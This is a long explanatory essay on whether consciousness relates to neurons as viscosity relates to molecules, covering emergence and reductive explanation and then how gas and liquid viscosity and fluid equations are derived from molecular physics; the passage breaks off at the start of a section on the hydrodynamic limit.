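# Consciousness and the fluid analogy: why viscosity can be derived from molecules, whether experience can, and what "consciousness per gram" would mean

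## The fluid analogy and the terms it uses

Philosophers and scientists use the fluid analogy to discuss how consciousness relates to the brain. A single water molecule is not liquid, but enough of them together at room temperature are, with nothing added except more molecules. According to the analogy, no single neuron is conscious either, but a person with a brain full of them is. Consciousness would then relate to neurons as liquidity or viscosity relates to molecules. Viscosity is a fluid's resistance to shear, which makes honey pour more slowly than water.

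Philosophers draw opposite conclusions from this analogy. John Searle, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, uses it to sketch an explanation in which brain processes cause consciousness and consciousness is a feature of the whole brain. He sees nothing mysterious in both being true. Galen Strawson, in *Realistic Monism*, thinks the analogy shows that an explanation is missing, because we can see how molecules sliding past one another amount to a liquid but can't see anything similar for experience. Colin McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, says the analogy disproves the theory Searle wanted it to support.

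Everyone in this dispute agrees about water, but they disagree about what "stands to" means in the sentence about neurons and, to some extent, about what "conscious" means. Searle writes that one cannot pick out a neuron and say that it is thinking about one's grandmother. His example is ambiguous because thinking about a grandmother includes both retrieving facts about her, which is a job that a brain does, and whatever it feels like to remember her. The analogy is much easier to accept for the retrieval than for the feeling.

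### Consciousness in the sense of experience

The argument is about the feeling, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. A creature has it when there is something it is like, for that creature, to be in the state it is in. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) traces this wording to Thomas Nagel, whose example was the bat. There is something it is like for a bat to find its way by echo, even if no human can imagine what.

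Experience is distinct from wakefulness. Doctors who treat severe brain injury distinguish arousal from awareness, and *Can she hear me?*, a paper on patients with such injuries, describes unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (formerly "vegetative state"), in which patients seem to be awake without being aware. They open their eyes, yawn and go through cycles of sleep and waking, yet show no sign of awareness of their surroundings. Dreamers are asleep but may be having vivid experiences, which is why *Bridging dream and wake states* treats dreaming as a mode of consciousness alongside waking.

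Consciousness is also not the same as being able to report anything. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* covers 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Of these, 241 gave no visible response to spoken commands. When the researchers gave the commands during brain imaging or while recording electrical activity from the scalp, 60 of the 241 (25%) responded in their brain activity. The true share may well be higher, since the same tests detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands. Such a response is evidence that a patient understood and carried out an instruction, and one still has to infer the experience. But the results do show that one can't conclude a patient has no experience just because they don't visibly respond.

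Intelligence is also different from consciousness, since a creature could be in pain without being clever. Learning is, roughly, changing one's behaviour appropriately in response to what happens around one, so anything that does this is learning by definition. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, uses this example to distinguish what he calls psychological concepts, which are defined by a causal role, from phenomenal ones. The meaning of the word "learning" explains why a system that adapts in all the right ways is learning, but no definition obviously explains why the system also feels something.

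### Supervenience and reductive explanation

Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts when no two situations can differ in the higher-level facts without also differing in the lower-level ones. For example, two jars of honey whose molecules match exactly, including their motions, will pour at the same speed under the same conditions. Many people on both sides of the debate over the fluid analogy would say that an exact duplicate of a brain would likewise have the same experience.

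This agreement is limited because "will not differ" can have two strengths. Chalmers calls the weaker one natural supervenience, in which the lower-level facts fix the higher-level facts given the laws of nature that happen to hold. In an ordinary gas, for example, temperature and volume fix the pressure of a given number of molecules, but only because a certain constant of nature has the value it has. A world with a different constant contains no contradiction. Logical supervenience is stronger, and requires that one cannot even coherently describe a case with the same lower-level facts and different higher-level ones. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which a god creates the world. Once the god had fixed every physical fact, nothing more would be needed for koalas to exist and eat as they do. If experience supervenes only naturally, the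 god would also have had to add a law that ties experiences to brains. Chalmers and his opponents can both accept "no mental difference without a physical difference", but he thinks our world needs such a law, while they think the physical facts are enough for experience, as they are for koalas.

A reductive explanation shows that a large-scale phenomenon follows from facts about its parts and their interactions. The first step is to say what the phenomenon is, usually by describing its structure and what it does, which is called a functional analysis. The second step is to show that the parts and their interactions meet that description.

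An explanation of why ice floats starts with what floating is. An object floats when it rests at the surface of a liquid that pushes up hard enough to carry its weight, and a solid lump does this if it weighs less than the same volume of the liquid. This analysis turns the question about floating into a question about density, which is why a gram of ice takes up more room than a gram of water. The rest of the explanation is about molecules. A water molecule can form weak attachments, called hydrogen bonds, to about four neighbours. In ice, these bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice with a good deal of empty space. When the ice melts, the lattice breaks up and molecules crowd into some of the gaps. Ice at its melting point has a density of about 0.917 grams per cubic centimetre, against 1.000 for the water around it, so it floats with roughly a twelfth of its volume above the surface.

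Someone who followed all of this and then asked why the ice also floats would have forgotten what floating is, since the physics has already explained it. Chalmers imagines the same complaint from a critic who grants that biologists have explained how an organism makes another organism like itself, but objects that they have left out reproduction.

Facts about hydrogen bonds explain floating only when combined with an analysis of what floating is. This analysis is often so obvious that nobody states it, which can make the molecular facts seem sufficient on their own. Much of the argument over the fluid analogy is about whether experience has an analysis of this kind. Those who think it has none speak of an explanatory gap, meaning that physical facts appear not to show why a state feels as it does, or why it feels like anything.

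A reductive explanation can stop short of the most fundamental level, as the account of ice did when it stopped at hydrogen bonds and left those to quantum mechanics. It can also apply to a phenomenon whose underlying parts differ from case to case, as they do for temperature in different media. It can even be beyond human understanding. A complete list of the molecular motions behind one episode of learning would explain that episode, though perhaps, as Chalmers says, only to a "superbeing".

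### Weak and strong emergence

In most discussions of the analogy, someone says that consciousness is emergent. The word is popular partly because people with very different positions can use it.

In the least demanding sense, an emergent property is a property of a whole that its parts could not have. Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls this nominal emergence and gives fluidity as an example. Being a circle is another of his examples, since a circle consists of points, which have no shape. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, says that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties by this standard.

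Temperature shows how little mystery the thin sense involves. In a simple gas, it is proportional to the average squared speed of the particles. Rizi (2025) explains in *What is emergence, after all?* that it makes no sense to assign a temperature to one particle, and that the temperature of N particles is precise only to within a fraction of about 1/√N. That fraction is a tenth for a hundred particles and about three parts in a trillion for 10²³, roughly the number in a laboratory flask. Temperature becomes better defined as the number of particles grows, but it is always an average over them.

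The distinction that matters for consciousness is between weak and strong emergence. A weakly emergent property is one that no part has but that one could in principle deduce from the parts and the laws they obey. A strongly emergent property also arises from the parts, but nobody could deduce it from them, even in principle. The classic statement of the strong view is C. D. Broad's, from 1925. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* presents him, Broad held that the parts completely determine such a property and that one still cannot, "even in theory", deduce it from full knowledge of those parts in isolation or in other arrangements. (Some authors use "weak" more narrowly. Bedau keeps it for properties that one can derive only by a long and tangled route, so his circle does not qualify. The broader use is handier for fluids, some of whose properties have quite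 short derivations.)

Liquidity is weakly emergent on the ordinary view. Searle calls consciousness emergent in an "utterly harmless" sense, the sense in which ice is solid and water is liquid (quoted in Robinson, 2023, *Searle and Subjectivity*). Chalmers also calls consciousness emergent, but he means that it is strongly emergent, and the one clear case of this in nature. Two people who agree that "consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" may therefore disagree about whether it emerges the way liquidity does.

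*Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, gives the impression that physicists mostly mean weak emergence, though it names two, Ellis and Drossel, who argue for strong emergence in ordinary condensed matter. Quantum field theory very accurately describes the electrons, quarks and other things that make up a brain, and it predicts how any given state of them will develop. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola resist calling consciousness strongly emergent because, they argue, this would mean that those predictions fail in the brain.

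That is a serious problem, but not everyone who believes in strong emergence faces it. Chalmers separates emergent behaviour from emergent qualities. If the behaviour of the whole brain is strongly emergent, some electrons move differently from how particle physics predicts. If only the quality of experience is strongly emergent, every electron can move exactly as predicted, and the extra laws specify which experiences accompany which brain states. But then experience seems to have no physical effects, which is an odd thing to believe about pain.

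### Hard to compute and impossible to deduce

Brains are very complicated, but complexity alone is not a sign of strong emergence. Langton's ant, an example in *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023), behaves in complicated ways even though it follows two simple rules. The ant lives on an endless grid of white squares. On a white square it turns left, paints the square black and steps forward; on a black square it turns right, paints the square white and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps it wanders with no visible order. Then it falls into a 104-step pattern that repeats forever and moves it away in a straight line.

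Nobody would guess the straight line from the two rules, and the known way to find it is to run them. But running them is a deduction, because anyone with pencil, paper and enough patience can get the line from the rules without any further law about ants. Zwirn uses the term "computational irreducibility" for behaviour that follows completely from the rules but that nobody can work out without going through more or less every step.

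The limit is stronger in the Game of Life, another grid with simple rules, because no general procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. But that question is about an endless future. The grid's state after a thousand steps still follows from the starting pattern and the rules.

By contrast, the claim that experience is strongly emergent concerns what can be deduced in principle. Chalmers imagines a being that knows where every particle is at every moment and can calculate without limit. He thinks it could work out the chemistry, biology and even economics, except for whatever in them depends on experience, but could not work out that anyone feels anything. Because the being already has unlimited computing power, whether he is right doesn't depend on how fast computers are.

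More ordinarily, a property has not been deduced *yet*. Early twentieth-century emergentists thought that many properties of chemical compounds could not be deduced, but a good number were later deduced from quantum physics. Kistler concludes from this record, in *The Material Mind*, that whatever looks underivable today will probably be derived from a better theory. The record should make anyone slow to call a deduction impossible, but it is less clear how far it applies to experience. Physics explained how a ruby absorbs and reflects light, while the dispute about experience concerns what it is like to see the ruby's red.

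### How much consciousness per gram?

Even if everyone agreed that experience follows from neurons as surely as ice's floating follows from hydrogen bonds, one could still ask how much consciousness there is in a gram of brain. This question has no settled literature. The most closely related question is whether an animal with a larger brain, or with more neurons, ought to count for more morally, which Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant* discusses.

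Whether experience can be explained in terms of smaller parts is a separate question from whether it has an amount per gram. Physicists can derive the viscosity of a gas from its molecules, but the gas has no viscosity per gram in the way that it has energy per gram. Combining two identical jars of honey doubles the amount of honey without making it any thicker. Electric charge can be meaningfully divided by mass, and J. J. Thomson measured this ratio for the electron in 1897, but physics has no account of the electron's charge in terms of smaller parts. So experience might turn out to be fully explainable and have no amount per gram, or to be as basic as charge and have one.

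"Consciousness per gram" also requires something to divide by mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the noun "consciousness" does not usually name a thing. It turns an adjective into a noun, as "squareness" does, or as "life" has done since biologists gave up the idea of a vital force. A cat is alive, but it would be strange to ask how much life it has per kilogram. A few philosophers think consciousness is more like an electromagnetic field, a real ingredient of the world in addition to the creatures that have it. On their view, asking about consciousness per gram is not a grammatical mistake, but they would still have to say what to measure.

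## How the viscosity of a gas or liquid follows from its molecules

The fluid analogy assumes that a fluid's viscosity follows from the behaviour of its molecules. This is true for gases, where a rough derivation takes a few lines of algebra and a careful one gives the viscosity of helium more accurately than anyone has measured it. Viscosity is harder to derive for liquids, and the best calculations for water still give different values.

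### Two plates with a fluid between them

Viscosity can be defined without mentioning molecules, as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell did in an 1866 lecture reprinted in *The Scientific Papers of James Clerk Maxwell*. He imagined a layer of air between two very wide horizontal plates. The lower plate stays still while the upper one slides sideways at a steady speed. The air next to each plate moves with it, so the air's speed rises evenly from zero at the bottom to the upper plate's speed at the top.

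The air drags on the upper plate, so something has to keep pushing it. The push per unit area is the shear stress. The velocity gradient is the plate's speed divided by the gap, or how much faster the air moves for each metre one goes up. Viscosity, written η (the Greek letter eta), is the number that connects them:

shear stress = η × velocity gradient

If the plates are a millimetre apart and the upper one moves at a centimetre per second, the velocity gradient is 10 per second. Water at 40 °C has a viscosity of about 0.00065 pascal-seconds (Pa·s), so the stress is 0.0065 pascals. On a plate of one square metre, the force equals the weight of about two-thirds of a gram. With honey between the plates, the force would be several thousand times as large.

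A force is a rate of transfer of momentum, which is mass times velocity. Pushing the upper plate sideways adds sideways momentum to the fluid. This momentum passes down from layer to layer and leaves through the lower plate. To derive viscosity from molecules, we therefore have to work out how fast they transfer this momentum from one layer to the next.

### Momentum carried from layer to layer

Gas molecules spend most of their time flying freely. At room temperature they move at hundreds of metres per second in all directions, and a flow of a centimetre per second adds only a tiny bias to that motion. Molecules constantly stray between layers of the flow. Those from a faster layer bring extra momentum in the direction of the flow, while those from a slower layer bring less than their new neighbours have. This speeds up the slow layers and slows down the fast ones. The same thing would happen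 to two trains moving at slightly different speeds on parallel tracks if passengers kept jumping between them in both directions.

To turn this into a formula, suppose the gas has n molecules per cubic metre, each of mass m, with an average speed v. The mean free path, λ (lambda), is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. We also need an imaginary horizontal surface somewhere in the gas.

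Roughly a third of the molecules are moving mainly up or down, and half of those are moving down. So about nv/6 molecules cross each square metre of the surface downwards every second, and the same number cross it upwards. A molecule coming down had its last collision about a distance λ above the surface, where it picked up the sideways speed of the gas at that height. If the velocity gradient is G, the gas up there is faster by λG, so the molecule brings an extra momentum of mλG. A molecule coming up from a distance λ below falls short by the same amount. The momentum that passes down through each square metre every second is therefore

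(nv/6) × 2mλG = (1/3) nmvλG

This is the shear stress. Dividing it by the velocity gradient G gives the viscosity:

η ≈ (1/3) nmvλ

Real molecules move at every angle, but averaging over all the angles gives the same factor of one-third.

The mean free path depends on how big the molecules are. If they are hard balls of diameter d, two of them collide when their centres come within a distance d of each other. A moving molecule thus sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of πd² and hits any molecule whose centre lies inside. If all the others stood still, it would travel 1/(nπd²) on average between hits. In fact the others move too. This makes the average speed of one molecule relative to another √2 times larger, and collisions more frequent by the same factor:

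λ = 1/(√2 nπd²)

Putting this into the formula for viscosity gives

η ≈ mv/(3√2 πd²)

The number of molecules per cubic metre, n, appears in the first formula for η but has cancelled out of this one.

### Maxwell's prediction and his test of it

According to this result, air does not become less viscous when most of it is pumped away. With half the molecules gone, only half as many cross from layer to layer, but each comes from twice as far away, where the flow speed differs by twice as much, so the two effects cancel. Maxwell, in *Illustrations of the Dynamical Theory of Gases* (1860), called this "very startling" and reported that the only experiment he knew of seemed to go against it. He had also accepted in advance that if experiments on gases disagreed with what follows from small, hard, colliding spheres, then such spheres could not explain gases.

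Maxwell then did the experiment himself in 1865. MacTutor's *James Clerk Maxwell* also credits his wife, Katherine. Three glass discs, each about 27 centimetres across, were mounted on an axis that hung from a steel wire inside a sealed vessel. Each disc hung between two fixed ones. Maxwell used magnets to set the hanging discs twisting to and fro, took the magnets away, and watched through a telescope how quickly the swings died down, which happens sooner in more viscous air.

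The wire resists twisting too, so he repeated the measurement with the three discs pressed together. This left two surfaces exposed to the air instead of six, and he used the difference to work out how much of the slowing was due to the air. He also kept the motion slow, with the rims moving at about two millimetres per second at most, so that no eddies formed.

Air at a pressure of half an inch of mercury turned out to be just as viscous as air at 30 inches, which is about normal atmospheric pressure and makes the air sixty times as dense. Even at the lower pressure, a molecule travelled only about four thousandths of a millimetre between collisions, less than a thousandth of the gap between the discs. In a much better vacuum, molecules would cross from disc to disc without hitting one another, so the derivation would no longer apply and the drag would fall.

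The theory was less accurate about temperature. The average speed v grows as the square root of the absolute temperature, so the viscosity of a gas of hard balls should too. (Honey, by contrast, gets runnier when warmed.) Maxwell used steam to heat the vessel from 11 °C to 85 °C, which raised the absolute temperature by 26%. If molecules were hard balls, the air's viscosity should have risen by 12%, but he measured a rise of 26%. He concluded that molecules are not hard balls and that they repel each other with a force that weakens as the fifth power of the distance. Later measurements put the rise for air at about 19%, which fits neither hard balls nor a fifth-power force.

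The result about density still held because, as Maxwell pointed out, viscosity is independent of density whatever force one assumes between molecules when they meet. How viscosity changes with temperature depends on the details of that force, which nobody in the 1860s knew.

### Argon, with numbers

Argon is a good gas to calculate with because its molecules are single, round atoms. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) they have an average speed of about 399 metres per second. Each has a mass of 6.63 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a diameter of about 3.4 ångströms, an ångström (Å) being a ten-billionth of a metre. At atmospheric pressure, the mean free path is about 800 Å, more than 200 times the diameter of the atom. The simple formula gives

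η ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s

The measured value is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is off by about a quarter. That isn't bad given the simplification that a third of the atoms move straight up and down.

Part of it comes from treating every atom as average. Faster atoms cross between layers more often. An atom also tends to keep some of its direction after a collision, so it carries part of its momentum further than one free path. In the 1910s, Sydney Chapman and David Enskog separately found a systematic way to include such effects. Their method starts from the Boltzmann equation, which describes how collisions change the spread of molecular velocities, and solves it by successive approximations. For hard balls, the first approximation is

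η = (5/16) √(πmkT)/(πd²)

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In effect, this replaces the factor of one-third with about 0.49. For argon at 300 kelvin it gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s, which is now about a tenth too high.

Most of the remaining discrepancy comes from treating the atoms as hard balls. Real argon atoms attract each other weakly before they touch, so an atom that would just have missed another gets deflected anyway. This makes each atom a slightly larger target than its diameter suggests, which shortens the free path and lowers the viscosity. To correct for this, one can replace πd² in the Chapman–Enskog formula with an effective target area, provided one knows the force between two atoms at every distance.

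### Why the diameter has to come from somewhere else

Either formula can be made to match the measured viscosity of argon exactly by choosing the diameter of the atoms. The simple formula matches if they are 3.0 Å across, and the Chapman–Enskog formula matches if they are 3.6 Å across. Matches obtained this way don't confirm either formula, since the two contradict each other and one adjustable number is enough to reproduce one measurement.

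In 1860, nobody could measure the size of a molecule, so Maxwell could not calculate the viscosity of air and worked backwards instead. From an existing measurement of the friction of air, he inferred that its molecules travel about 1/447,000 of an inch between collisions and collide some eight billion times a second. Because he had inferred these numbers from the friction, they couldn't also serve as evidence that the theory gets the viscosity right.

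People still fit a model of a gas to its measured viscosity when they need the model for some other purpose. *Bulk viscosity of dilute monatomic gases* (2022) compares four simple models of the force between argon atoms and keeps the one that best reproduces the standard viscosity data, with an atomic diameter of 3.3952 Å. This is sensible because the paper is about bulk viscosity, a different property, but nobody could then cite the good fit as an explanation of argon's ordinary viscosity. A fitted theory can still be tested, because a diameter chosen to match the viscosity at one temperature must also give the right viscosity at all others. Models that treat atoms as hard balls fail this test.

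It is better to calculate the force between atoms from quantum mechanics, as *Thermophysical properties of argon gas from improved two-body interaction potential* (2023) does for argon. The calculation starts from the energy of a pair of argon atoms at each distance, which follows from the behaviour of their electrons. It includes relativistic effects on the electrons, which change the depth of the attraction by about half a percent. Solving the Schrödinger equation for two approaching atoms then shows how strongly they deflect each other at each collision energy. Averaging over the energies that occur at a given temperature gives the effective target area, and the Chapman–Enskog formula turns this into a viscosity.

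This calculation uses no viscosity measurements, and we can check the forces without studying flow. Two cold argon atoms can bind loosely and vibrate. The calculated energy of their lowest vibration is −84.43 ± 0.34 cm⁻¹, and the measured value is −84.47 cm⁻¹. The calculations also give the atom's size. *Transport coefficients of multi-component mixtures of noble gases* (Sharipov and Benites, 2020) uses a calculated force for which the energy of a pair of argon atoms crosses from attraction to repulsion at 3.36 Å. The round figure of 3.4 Å in the formulas above was therefore reasonable.

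For argon, the full calculation agrees with the best measurements to within a few tenths of a percent, according to Garberoglio, Gaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Ab initio Calculation of Fluid Properties for Precision Metrology*, a review of how such calculations now serve the science of measurement. ("Ab initio" means from first principles.)

### Helium as a standard of viscosity

Helium has only two electrons per atom, so physicists can calculate the force between two helium atoms far more precisely than for any other gas. Sharipov and Benites put the resulting uncertainty in helium's calculated viscosity at about one part in 100,000. For argon it is one part in 10,000, and for neon and krypton one part in 1,000.

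No measurement of helium's viscosity is nearly as accurate as the value calculated from theory. Laboratories have therefore stopped using helium to test the theory and now use the theory to calibrate their instruments. The ratio of another gas's viscosity to helium's is much easier to measure than either viscosity on its own, because many of the instrument's errors cancel. Multiplying this ratio by helium's calculated viscosity gives the viscosity of the other gas.

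In 2012, according to Garberoglio and colleagues, Robert Berg and Michael Moldover gathered 235 viscosity ratios for eleven gases near 25 °C, measured over more than fifty years with 18 instruments that worked on five different principles. Using the calculated viscosity of helium as their reference, they obtained the viscosities of the other ten gases, including argon, nitrogen and methane, to within about 0.03%. This is less than a tenth of the uncertainty that experimenters had claimed for direct measurements. The ratios from one instrument, a magnetically suspended rotating cylinder, did not fit the rest, and the mismatch led to a better theory of that instrument.

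For a long time, physicists measured how gases flow to learn about the forces between molecules. For helium, they now use the forces between its atoms to calculate how it flows, which Garberoglio and colleagues call a "paradigm reversal". This is one of the strongest cases in science of deriving a large-scale property from small parts.

It covers only thin gases, though, in which molecules collide two at a time. Once a gas is dense enough for three molecules to collide at once, its viscosity depends on density, and Garberoglio and colleagues write that no rigorous theory yet exists for even the first small correction for density.

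### Liquids and the Green–Kubo formula

In a liquid, each molecule is always in contact with several others, so the idea of a mean free path no longer makes much sense. Most of the momentum passes through the forces between neighbours instead of travelling with molecules that change places. The picture of jumping passengers therefore fails for liquids. Water at 40 °C has little more than a third of its viscosity at freezing point, whereas the picture implies that fluids become more viscous as they warm.

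Physicists use a different route for liquids, the Green–Kubo formula, after Melville Green and Ryogo Kubo, who developed it in the 1950s. It needs no plates and no flow. Even in a glass of water at rest, the molecules jostle, and at any moment they happen to be pulling a little more one way than the other. This produces a small shear stress, σ, which flickers around zero. The formula is

η = (V/kT) ∫₀^∞ ⟨σ(0) σ(t)⟩ dt

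where V is the volume of the sample. To use it, one takes the stress at some moment, multiplies it by the stress a time t later, and averages over a great many starting moments. The angle brackets stand for this average. When t is very short, the two stresses are nearly the same and the average is large. As t grows, the later stress has less and less to do with the earlier one, and the average sinks to zero. The integral sign says to add up the area under that curve. Multiplying the area by V/kT gives the viscosity.

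The formula works because a small stress dies away in the same way whether chance or a moving plate produced it. The stress lasts longer in a thick liquid than in a runny one because the molecules get in each other's way and rearrange more slowly, so the area is larger.

The formula is exact for slow flows, but σ is hard to get. One has to simulate the liquid by calculating the force on every atom, moving all the atoms forward by a tiny fraction of a second, and repeating this millions of times. Noise is also a problem, because the long tail of the curve adds random errors to the area well after the true signal has faded.

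### The viscosity of water from first principles

Hardly anyone attempted this for water until recently. An exact quantum-mechanical treatment of hundreds of water molecules requires far too much computation, so chemists use one of many approximations called density functionals, which estimate the energy from how the electrons are spread through space.

In *Viscosity in water from first-principles and deep-neural-network simulations*, Malosso, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a functional called PBE to simulate 64 water molecules for 400 trillionths of a second, which took more than five million steps. They then trained a neural network to imitate the quantum-mechanical forces with a small fraction of the computation. At 454 kelvin, the direct simulation gave a viscosity of 0.383 millipascal-seconds (mPa·s), with an uncertainty of 0.023, and the network gave 0.402. The network gave the same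 viscosity for 512 molecules as for 64, and nearly the same for 4,096, as expected for an intensive quantity.

They chose such a high temperature because PBE puts the melting point of ice around 140 degrees too high. A second functional, SCAN, puts it at 312 kelvin instead of 273. Liquids become much more viscous near their freezing points, so at any given temperature both functionals make water too viscous. Malosso and colleagues therefore compared simulated and real water at temperatures equally far from their respective melting points. In this comparison, SCAN agrees very well with experiment above the melting point, but it makes supercooled water too viscous. PBE makes water flow too easily.

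Shifting the temperature by 39 degrees is less suspect than choosing the diameter to fit the viscosity, because the size of the shift comes from the melting of ice and not from any viscosity, and because the shift doesn't correct PBE's result. But the calculation is no longer entirely from first principles, since it relies on the melting point of real ice.

*Dynamical properties of ab initio water from machine-learning potentials* (Montero de Hijes, Neubeck and colleagues, June 2026) compared six functionals in the same way. The table lists the results beside standard values for real water.

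| Functional | Melting point (K) | Viscosity near 297 K (mPa·s) | Viscosity at own melting point (mPa·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPBE-D3/zd | 278 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| revPBE-D3/zd | 283 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| revPBE0-D3/BJ | 289 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| SCAN | 299 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| PBE0-D3/zd | 303 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| PBE0-D3/BJ | 330 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Real water | 273 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

At room temperature, the highest prediction is almost nine times the lowest. At each functional's own melting point, the highest is only about one and a half times the lowest, and real water falls in the middle. Most of the disagreement is therefore about where water freezes. (Even this depends on who does the calculation, since Malosso and colleagues had SCAN melting at 312 kelvin and not 299.)

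RPBE-D3/zd does best overall, but picking the best of six approximations after comparing their results is not quite a prediction. Montero de Hijes and colleagues then tested it at other temperatures and pressures. It did well on the whole, with its worst errors in very cold water near ordinary pressure. It also reproduces an unusual property of cold water, which flows more easily when squeezed. In the simulations at 270 kelvin, the viscosity falls from 5.2 to 1.5 mPa·s as the density rises from 800 to 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and rises at higher densities.

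Montero de Hijes and colleagues say that no first-principles method yet gets all the important properties of water right. A functional that gives the correct density can give the wrong viscosity.

More accurate quantum chemistry improves predictions of water's viscosity but does not make them exact. In *NEP-MB-pol*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained their model on calculations more accurate than those using density functionals, and fitted nothing to experiments on water. At 280 kelvin, the model's viscosity was about 40% too low. Hydrogen nuclei are so light that classical mechanics does not describe their motion exactly, and correcting for this reduced the error to about 20%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rest to small inaccuracies in the forces, to which viscosity is very sensitive.

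The 20% error for water is much larger than helium's one part in 100,000, but researchers know its cause. The behavior of electrons is hard to calculate, so the calculated forces between molecules are slightly wrong. More accurate forces should give a more accurate viscosity, and researchers working on water don't doubt that its viscosity follows from these forces.

Physicists can be so confident that viscosity follows from molecules because viscosity, η, was defined from the start by what a fluid does, as the stress per unit of velocity gradient. Stress is the flow of momentum through a surface, and molecules carry momentum and pass it on, so facts about molecules can account for it. In his 1866 lecture, Maxwell expressly declined to explain why air is viscous and only measured how viscous it is. He could do this because the definition specifies what to measure, whatever the cause. The definition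 does not cover how thick honey feels to the person stirring it, and none of these derivations is meant to explain that feeling.

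## How the equations of fluid flow follow from particle motion

Knowing a fluid's viscosity is not enough to work out how it will move around a spoon or through a pipe. For that, physicists use the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid whose density hardly changes, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, p is the pressure divided by the density, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the viscosity divided by the density. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side is the sum of the accelerations caused by differences in pressure and by drag from neighbouring fluid moving at a different speed. The second equation means that as much fluid enters any region as leaves it. Dropping the viscosity term gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

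None of these symbols refers to a molecule. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of problems for the new century. Part of the sixth was to find the mathematical steps that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma completed those steps for a thin gas in 2025. Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work, which Kenig describes in *On particles and waves* (2026).

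### From colliding balls to the Boltzmann equation

The proof goes through an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann published in 1872. Boltzmann did not try to follow every molecule in a gas. He used a function f(t, x, v), which is roughly the share of molecules that are near the place x at time t with a velocity near v. It changes because molecules fly from place to place and because collisions change their velocities:

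∂f/∂t + v·∇f = α ∫∫ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) [(v − v₁)·ω]₊ dω dv₁

The left side describes how molecules move between collisions, and the right side describes the collisions. The term f f₁ counts collisions between molecules with velocities v and v₁, which change both velocities, and f′f₁′ counts collisions that leave molecules with velocities v and v₁. The factor in square brackets accounts for molecules colliding more often when they approach each other faster. The double integral adds up the contributions from all velocities v₁ and all angles of impact ω, and α is the overall collision rate.

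Using the product f f₁ means assuming that the molecules are independent of each other before they collide. To count collisions between two kinds of molecule, one has to know how often they are side by side. Boltzmann calculated this by multiplying their separate frequencies, as one would for two dice.

Collisions destroy this independence. After two balls bounce off each other, their velocities are correlated. This doesn't matter if they never meet again, but if each then bounces off something else and they collide a second time, the product gives the wrong rate.

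Mathematicians make repeat collisions between the same two balls rare by taking the kinetic limit. They let the number of balls, N, grow and the diameter of each ball, ε, shrink while Nε² stays fixed. A ball's target area is proportional to ε², so each ball keeps colliding at the same rate. For example, halving the diameter and using four times as many balls leaves the collision rate unchanged, but the balls fill half as much space, and any particular ball is a smaller target for one it has already hit.

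In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that Newton's laws lead to the Boltzmann equation in this limit, but only for a small fraction of the average time between collisions. In argon at atmospheric pressure, this average time is about a fifth of a billionth of a second. Lanford wrote f as a sum over collision histories, which include the balls that a given ball has hit, the balls that those had hit before, and so on. The sum converges only for short times. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that after about one collision per ball, the groups of balls linked by past collisions are expected to become enormous. Many of their histories then contain loops, in which balls already linked by earlier collisions collide with each other.

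Deng, Hani and Ma divided time into short layers and carried the collision history over from each layer to the next. They drew every history as a diagram with a node for each collision. A loop in the diagram should make a history less likely by some power of ε, because sending a ball back towards a tiny target takes finely tuned velocities. However, the number of possible diagrams grows very quickly, and loops can be so entangled that several together are hardly less likely than one. Most of the proof is a procedure for cutting diagrams into small pieces in an order that extracts enough of these small factors to outweigh the number of diagrams. For groups of balls that collide with one another many times, the proof relies on a 1998 theorem that a given number of hard balls in open space can collide only a limited number of times.

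Deng, Hani and Ma's first proof, from 2024, was for balls in infinite space, which eventually spread out and stop colliding. Their 2025 proof covers a box whose opposite faces are joined, so that a ball leaving on one side comes back on the other. The balls in this box never stop colliding, but the proof shows that repeated collisions have a negligible effect on the statistics.

The theorem requires identical hard spheres that obey Newton's laws, in a gas that becomes increasingly dilute as the limit is taken. The spheres must start with random positions and velocities, independent of one another except that they can't overlap. Their initial distribution must vary smoothly from place to place and include very few extremely fast spheres. The Boltzmann equation must also have a well-behaved solution up to the time in question. Under these conditions, the true distribution of a single sphere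 differs from f by no more than a small power of ε, and the spheres in any small group remain almost independent of one another. The theorem assumes independence only at the start, whereas Boltzmann had to assume it at every moment.

The condition about solutions is a real restriction, because mathematicians do not know whether well-behaved solutions last forever for gases in general. They do know that such solutions last forever if the gas starts close enough to equilibrium.

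### From the Boltzmann equation to flow

The second stage is the hydrodynamic limit, in which the collision rate α goes to infinity, so the mean free path shrinks to zero relative to the size of the box.

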